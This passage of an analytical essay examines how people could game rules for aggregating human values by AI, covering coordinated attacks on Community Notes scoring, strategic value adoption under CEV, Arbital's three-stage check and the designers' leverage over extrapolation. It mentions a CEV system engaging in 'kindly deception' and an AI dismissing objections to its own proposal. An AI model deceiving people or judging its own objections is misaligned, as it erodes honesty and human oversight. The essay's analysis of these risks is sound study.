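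This weakens several of the attacks on agreement rules. Copies and false names add nothing, because an objection counts once no matter how many people raise it. The hold-out in the worked case gains 10 units from the proposal, so she would have to invent a reason for opposing it. But anyone with a language model can easily invent reasons, and a group that must answer every new objection may never finish. A deadline for new objections would help, with an exception for evidence that nobody could have had earlier.

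Giving reasons does little to show that a disagreement is real if people can pick the reasons from a list. Raters on Community Notes can tick a box saying, for example, that a note lacks reliable sources. If enough of them do, the score the note needs to be shown rises from 0.40 to 0.50, so hostile raters can do more damage by ticking boxes.

Asking for reasons can also show where a disagreement might be resolved. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that preference data record what people want but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way, each group has arguments that the other could answer, and they might find a policy that meets both concerns. The preference data alone make their disagreement look like a difference in taste.

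This rule disadvantages sincere people who can't explain themselves well and those whose objections can't be settled by evidence. Engineers can answer doubts about a protocol by showing that it works, but no one can show a believer that a sacred site isn't sacred. If the chair counts her objection as addressed once someone has replied, she loses her veto, but if the chair waits until she is satisfied, the rule again requires unanimity. An AI should not judge whether it has answered objections to its own proposal, since it could then dismiss any of them.

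### Consistency, coordination and random samples

A reviewer can also compare an objection with the person's other answers. If someone opposes a dam because it would harm fish, but has accepted three other plans that harm more fish, she may have another motive. The test is weak against people who prepare. The attack on Community Notes begins by giving each account a consistent history, so its accounts would pass. The test can also wrongly flag honest people, who often contradict themselves.

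Even an accurate test would mostly flag honest people if liars were rare. Suppose 1,000 proposals each have a single objector, and 50 of the objectors are hold-outs. A test that catches 90% of hold-outs and wrongly flags 10% of sincere objectors would flag 45 hold-outs and 95 sincere people. If the AI ignored everyone it flagged, it would override about two sincere objections for every false one. A flag is therefore a better reason to ask the objector further questions than to discard their vote.

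Signs of coordination are also hard to interpret. X looks for accounts that rate alike. It also recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and waits for more ratings if the result is low. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published. In their simulation, a coordinated attack cut that share from about 20% to 1%. But members of a church or a trade union may vote alike because they share values or have discussed the matter. Small minorities depend most on organising, so a penalty for voting alike would hurt them most. A designer could instead wait for more ratings whenever votes look coordinated, which would slow an attacker down without silencing a community.

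Random sampling doesn't require anyone to judge motives. If the AI chooses whom to ask, people can't get extra influence by turning up in large numbers. Fake identities in the population being sampled would still appear in the sample, so the rule would need a higher threshold to allow for fake votes.

Sampling works much better with a two-thirds rule than with unanimity. If the AI asks ten of the 100 people and acts when all ten agree, it has a 90% chance of missing a lone objector. If there are ten objectors, it has a 33% chance of missing them all. X avoids this by using its sample only as an extra check. Everyone can still rate a note, and a poor result from the sample can stop publication, but a good result isn't enough to get the note published. This guards against feigned agreement without weakening sincere objections, but it doesn't stop people from withholding agreement.

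## Predicting values instead of asking for them

A careful liar can get past consistency checks and requests for reasons, because both rely on what people say and do. CEV seems to avoid this problem, since the AI would predict what people would want after reflection instead of asking them. If it predicted their real values correctly, lying would be useless. Anyone who had adopted a value to gain an advantage would drop it on reflection, and the simulated people would not bargain, so nobody could extract concessions. Nobody would then gain by gaming the rule, and a designer would not need caps, budgets or penalties.

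This conclusion needs all three premises, and each of them is doubtful.

### Reading values from evidence

A complete readout of each person's brain would expose lies about their values, but Yudkowsky also allows for an approximate model of each mind. The AI would have to build this model from evidence such as messages, purchases and votes, all of which people can fake.

People already behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any unless the other accepts. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these people changed their choices to teach the AI to offer fair splits, whether or not they stood to benefit.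 Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* found that people would even give up money to do this. An AI therefore can't assume that costly behaviour shows what someone would want if nobody were learning from it.

An AI could discount such evidence, but that hurts sincere people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people sincerely oppose a plan. 80 of them have protested against it for years, and so have 45 people who don't really object. Someone with a record of protest is 64% likely to be sincere. If another 180 people start protesting to gain an advantage, the likelihood falls to 26%. The AI's estimate is still right on average, but the fakers gain weight they shouldn't have, and the sincere protesters lose more than half of theirs.

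People can also plant false evidence about others. An uncontacted tribe leaves no messages, so without a brain readout the AI would have to rely on what the tribe's neighbours say about it, and the neighbours may lie to get its land.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI may not need an accurate model of each individual. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something without knowing which ones. One person's forged record would hardly affect such an estimate, though a large campaign of forgery could. The estimate would be enough for a two-thirds rule, but it could never show that nobody objects, so unanimity needs an accurate model of every person. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations become conscious, which may limit how accurate those models can be.

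### Values adopted for advantage

In Yudkowsky's example, reflection removes Fred's wish to kill Steve only because the wish conflicts with Fred's own belief that hatred never justifies killing.

A woman who taught herself to detest a proposal in order to gain leverage might stop detesting it once she remembered why she started. But after twenty years, her friendships, her work and her idea of the person she wants to be may all depend on opposing it. If the AI showed her how her opposition began, she could reply that she had found the truth for a bad reason, as people sometimes do.

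Treiman and colleagues found a small-scale version of this. They invited participants to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept their changed behaviour, even though the reason for adopting it was gone. However, this was a habit from a short game, which is very different from a moral conviction.

Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, disagree about how far learning can undo a preference. One argues that preferences depend on beliefs about what satisfying them will bring. A person stops wanting to go to a restaurant on learning that it is closed, and food poisoning can make a favourite dish disgusting. Another replies that someone who dislikes beer could learn to like it and be glad, or leave it alone and miss nothing. She would endorse either outcome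 on reflection, so which one she reaches depends on her history. The second view seems more plausible for values that bring their own rewards, such as comradeship, and those are the ones a campaigner would choose to spread.

A leader can also teach a value to children, who then have no ulterior motive for the AI to find. The AI could discount a value if the teacher's motive was to gain votes, but that would penalise the child for her teacher's motive. Nearly all parents hope to pass on their values, so it would also be hard to tell which parents were gaming the rule.

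The AI could also extrapolate people as they were on some past date. Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, so a later date might not exclude people who had already prepared for it. With an earlier date, the AI would have to reconstruct minds from old records, and people born after that date would have no mind from that time to extrapolate.

### Whether reflection removes cruelty

Some people want to harm others for its own sake, and the random default would give them great power. If reflection removed such wishes, this danger would disappear. Habryka (2026) argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that even a dictator would probably want a good future if he could learn anything and had nothing to fear. Much of what dictators do, such as buying off allies and crushing rivals, is needed to stay in power. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty that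 most humans share.

Habryka accepts that such a man might torture his existing enemies. But he thinks the man would have to create huge numbers of new victims for the harm to outweigh the good in a vast future, and that few people can be that fanatical and stay in power. He is more than 90% confident about Putin. He is comparing such a future with one that is empty of value or shaped by inhuman minds, and he still wants the values of many people to count.

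Several commenters think he underestimates cruelty. Some people enjoy dominating others and might find as much richness in new forms of cruelty as other people find in art. A zealot may at first want unbelievers to suffer because God wills it, then come to see their suffering as part of a just world. He could still want this after losing his faith. An obsessive hater might realise that reflection could make him relent, and so reflect only in ways that protect his hatred.

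Other commenters doubt that a dictator would reflect at all, because he could use an AI to become cleverer without re-examining his values. This matters less for CEV, because the AI does the extrapolating. But Yudkowsky wants people "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and someone might wish the AI to leave his hatred unchanged.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, gives 5% to 50% as a guess for the share of people who would go on hurting others even with godlike knowledge and nothing to fear. One commenter thinks that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and another thinks that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection. Nobody has data on what people would want after reflection.

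Researchers have measured how people start out. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a survey by the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues, and nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined data from 16 samples and estimated that about 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, or 1.2% by a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour. Sharpe and colleagues (2023) give Habryka some support, because they found that even people with strong traits of this kind rated them as more unlikeable than likeable. Someone who dislikes his own cruelty may well lose it on reflection, but some people are comfortable with theirs.

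If 1% of people stayed cruel, a random group of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and under unanimity one is enough to block an action. Under the two-thirds rule, five people in 100 could neither block nor force an action on their own, while 50 could block any action but not force one.

Cruel people's wishes may also cancel out. Yudkowsky points out that opposing sides in a conflict hate each other, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King cared about everyone, so their wishes add up. Such canceling helps when people hate different groups, but not when most of them hate the same one.

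### Checking the result

The third premise, that simulated people don't bargain, is false in the parliamentary version of CEV, where the delegates' purpose is to bargain. Cederborg's objection to that version, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, depends on the deals they would make. Even without delegates, the simulated people know what the AI knows, including whether anyone will check the result before the AI acts on it, so they could shape their wishes to pass the check.

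Arbital explains why checking is both useful and risky by imagining that the ancient Greeks build a CEV system. If they look at the result, they may reject it in horror because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they don't look, a fault in the system may turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, one person could look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the builders learn nothing else.

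The page also considers a result that the AI could reach without error. Suppose 90% of people, however well the AI extrapolates their values, would allow anyone to create and enslave artificial people. Those who built or funded the AI are among the 10% who find this abhorrent, but the majority's preference is strong enough to outweigh theirs. Fairness to the majority is a weak reason to go ahead, because it ignores the artificial people. Arbital proposes a three-stage procedure.

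| Stage | Whose values the AI extrapolates | What it deletes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone alive | Any worry about the coming check | The result goes to stage 2 |
| 2 | The project's contributors, weighted by contribution | Any thought that the fallback or a fresh start would be better | If they vote yes, the AI acts on the result; if no, it goes to stage 3 |
| 3 | Everyone alive, minus the parts of people that would act unilaterally and without concern for others | Any worry about the coming check | The contributors vote again; if they vote no, the AI shuts down |

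The contributors can't amend anything. After a shutdown, the builders rethink the project or follow a plan that they agreed on beforehand.

### Deleting strategic thoughts

The deletions in stages 1 and 3 stop the check from affecting what people ask for. Without them, the 90% could work out how much slavery the contributors would tolerate and ask for exactly that much. The worry described on Arbital comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. An extrapolated person who reasoned this way would take the check into account even before it happened.

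The deletion in stage 2 stops the contributors from acting as hold-outs. If they value the first result at 6, the fallback at 9 and a shutdown at 0, they would reject an acceptable result to get the fallback. Once the AI has deleted that thought, they judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow, so they vote yes.

It is hard to delete these thoughts without changing people's values. A woman may worry about the check because she believes that no small group should have a veto over humanity. That political conviction probably also affects what she thinks about courts, armies and the AI itself. If the AI deletes only the worry, she will have it again as soon as she thinks about who built the AI. Deleting the conviction as well would change her values, so the AI would no longer be extrapolating her.

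The AI could instead leave her values alone and make her simulated self believe that there is no check. But CEV is supposed to be based on what people would want if they knew more, and deceiving her would make her know less. She might also guess the truth, since builders who feared a terrible result would probably check for one. To prevent that, the AI would have to hide much of what she knows about people.

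Deletion also affects people unevenly. It takes nothing from someone who has never compromised, but if someone moderates her wishes because others must live with the result, the AI may mistake that restraint for strategy and delete it. Someone who judges every outcome by comparing it with the alternatives may also have no opinion left once the AI removes those alternatives.

Even perfect deletion would apply only to the simulated people. Living people can read about the procedure years in advance and change their values or their children's. The AI would then find the new values with no strategic thoughts to delete.

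### Who could abuse the veto and the filter

Since funding counts as contributing, a government or company that paid for most of the project could decide both of the contributors' votes.

Yudkowsky would let programmers stop the AI but not adjust its result. If they could keep stopping and restarting it, however, they could influence the result by rejecting the ones they disliked. He would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Choosing among sixteen results would give them four bits, and even one bit can matter enormously when it decides between freedom and slavery. Arbital's procedure also has three possible endings, so the contributors' influence stays within 1.6 bits only if a shutdown ends the project. If they may redesign the AI and run it again, their influence has no limit.

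The filter in stage 3 removes any part of a person that, if given unchecked power, would not extrapolate other people's wishes or care about their welfare. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when the builders unilaterally leave them out.

How the designers interpret that "or" affects whom the filter removes. A devoted paternalist cares about other people's welfare but would never ask what they want. The filter removes her if failing either test is enough, but keeps her if a person has to fail both. Whoever settles the wording could therefore exclude a whole tradition of thought. The filter could also leave a very small electorate. If 90 of 100 people are entirely selfish, only ten remain, and under a two-thirds rule seven of those ten could force an action on everyone.

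The contributors are an awkward case, because they already claim the power to reject what everyone else wants. They can say they use it only to prevent a horror, but a fanatic would also say that.

### What the designers decide

A designer who never edits the result can still influence it through the method, because someone has to decide things such as how far the AI should extrapolate.

Yudkowsky's own example shows how that decision could favour one side. He imagines that the al-Qaeda programmers, knowing that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, would advise him to extrapolate to medium distance, which includes wishes people would accept only after long education and argument. The programmers would expect everyone to accept Islam by that point. They might be wrong, but they would be choosing the distance for the result they expected. A designer who could run trial extrapolations could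 see the results of different distances before choosing one.

In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Cederborg argues that no extrapolation distance is objectively correct. If the AI stops early, people may never understand what is wrong with the plan, but if it goes further, any mistake in the designers' idea of a human mind may have worse effects.

The order of the steps matters too. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler with godlike powers. If he learns economics and psychology first, he discovers that Jews did not cause the things he blamed them for and gives up his antisemitism. But if he first gains the ability to modify his own mind, he may make his hatred permanent before learning anything that could weaken it.

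A commenter replies that CEV is meant to consider every order. Where the orders lead to different wishes, the AI treats the person as unpredictable and gives the wishes less weight. But the commenter admits that Yudkowsky's essay does not settle how much weight each order should get, and designers could exploit this. Suppose the AI tries four orders and one leaves a man cruel, so he counts as 25% cruel. If the designers add two slight variations on that order, he counts as 50% cruel, though nothing about him has changed.

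Yudkowsky would let the AI try more than one distance and a second order if the first attempt produced no agreement, as long as it searched only a few possibilities and accepted the first adequate one. The limit matters because a long search is likely to find agreement by accident. If each setting had an independent 10% chance of producing false agreement, the chance of at least one false agreement would be 19% with two settings and 81% with sixteen.

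Cederborg explains why trying to catch a bad method by requiring the extrapolated person to approve of it can backfire. Suppose an extrapolation of a man called Steve could produce Dave, who approves of any method that produces Dave. If Steve fully understood this, he would reject every method that favours minds like Dave. The approval test therefore excludes the versions of Steve who see the problem, and leaves Dave or a version who doesn't see it. The real Steve doesn't object because he doesn't see the problem either, and the AI doesn't object because the method defines its goal.

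A veto for an extrapolated judge has a similar weakness. In another of Cederborg's examples, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, and their method turns Steve into something not quite human. The extrapolated Steve sees the mistake but feels that a non-human has no right to stop a human project, so it lets a terrible plan go ahead. Arbital's contributors would also be extrapolated, so the same mistake could disable their veto. Cederborg doesn't oppose such checks, but compares them to a seat belt, which is dangerous if the driver wearing it starts to believe that crashes are harmless.

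Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices may greatly affect humanity's future, and adds that a bird chirping outside their window might too. Unlike the programmers, the bird can't foresee the effect and has no reason to want it. Designers could make the effects of their choices harder for themselves to foresee by fixing the distance, the orders and their weights before anyone is able to run the extrapolation. Where several settings seem equally reasonable, a public lottery could choose among them, though someone would still have to decide which settings to include.

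They could also set some limits that the extrapolation cannot change. *Position* considers an AI that concludes that idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. A CEV system would then deceive people, but an AI with a fixed rule of honesty would not. Such a rule limits what anyone, including the designers, can gain by gaming the extrapolation. Yudkowsky refuses to write in a list of rights because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. This is a serious objection to a long list, but a weaker one to a few prohibitions. Everyone can read and dispute those in advance, whereas hardly anyone outside the project could tell how the choice of distance or order had favoured one side.
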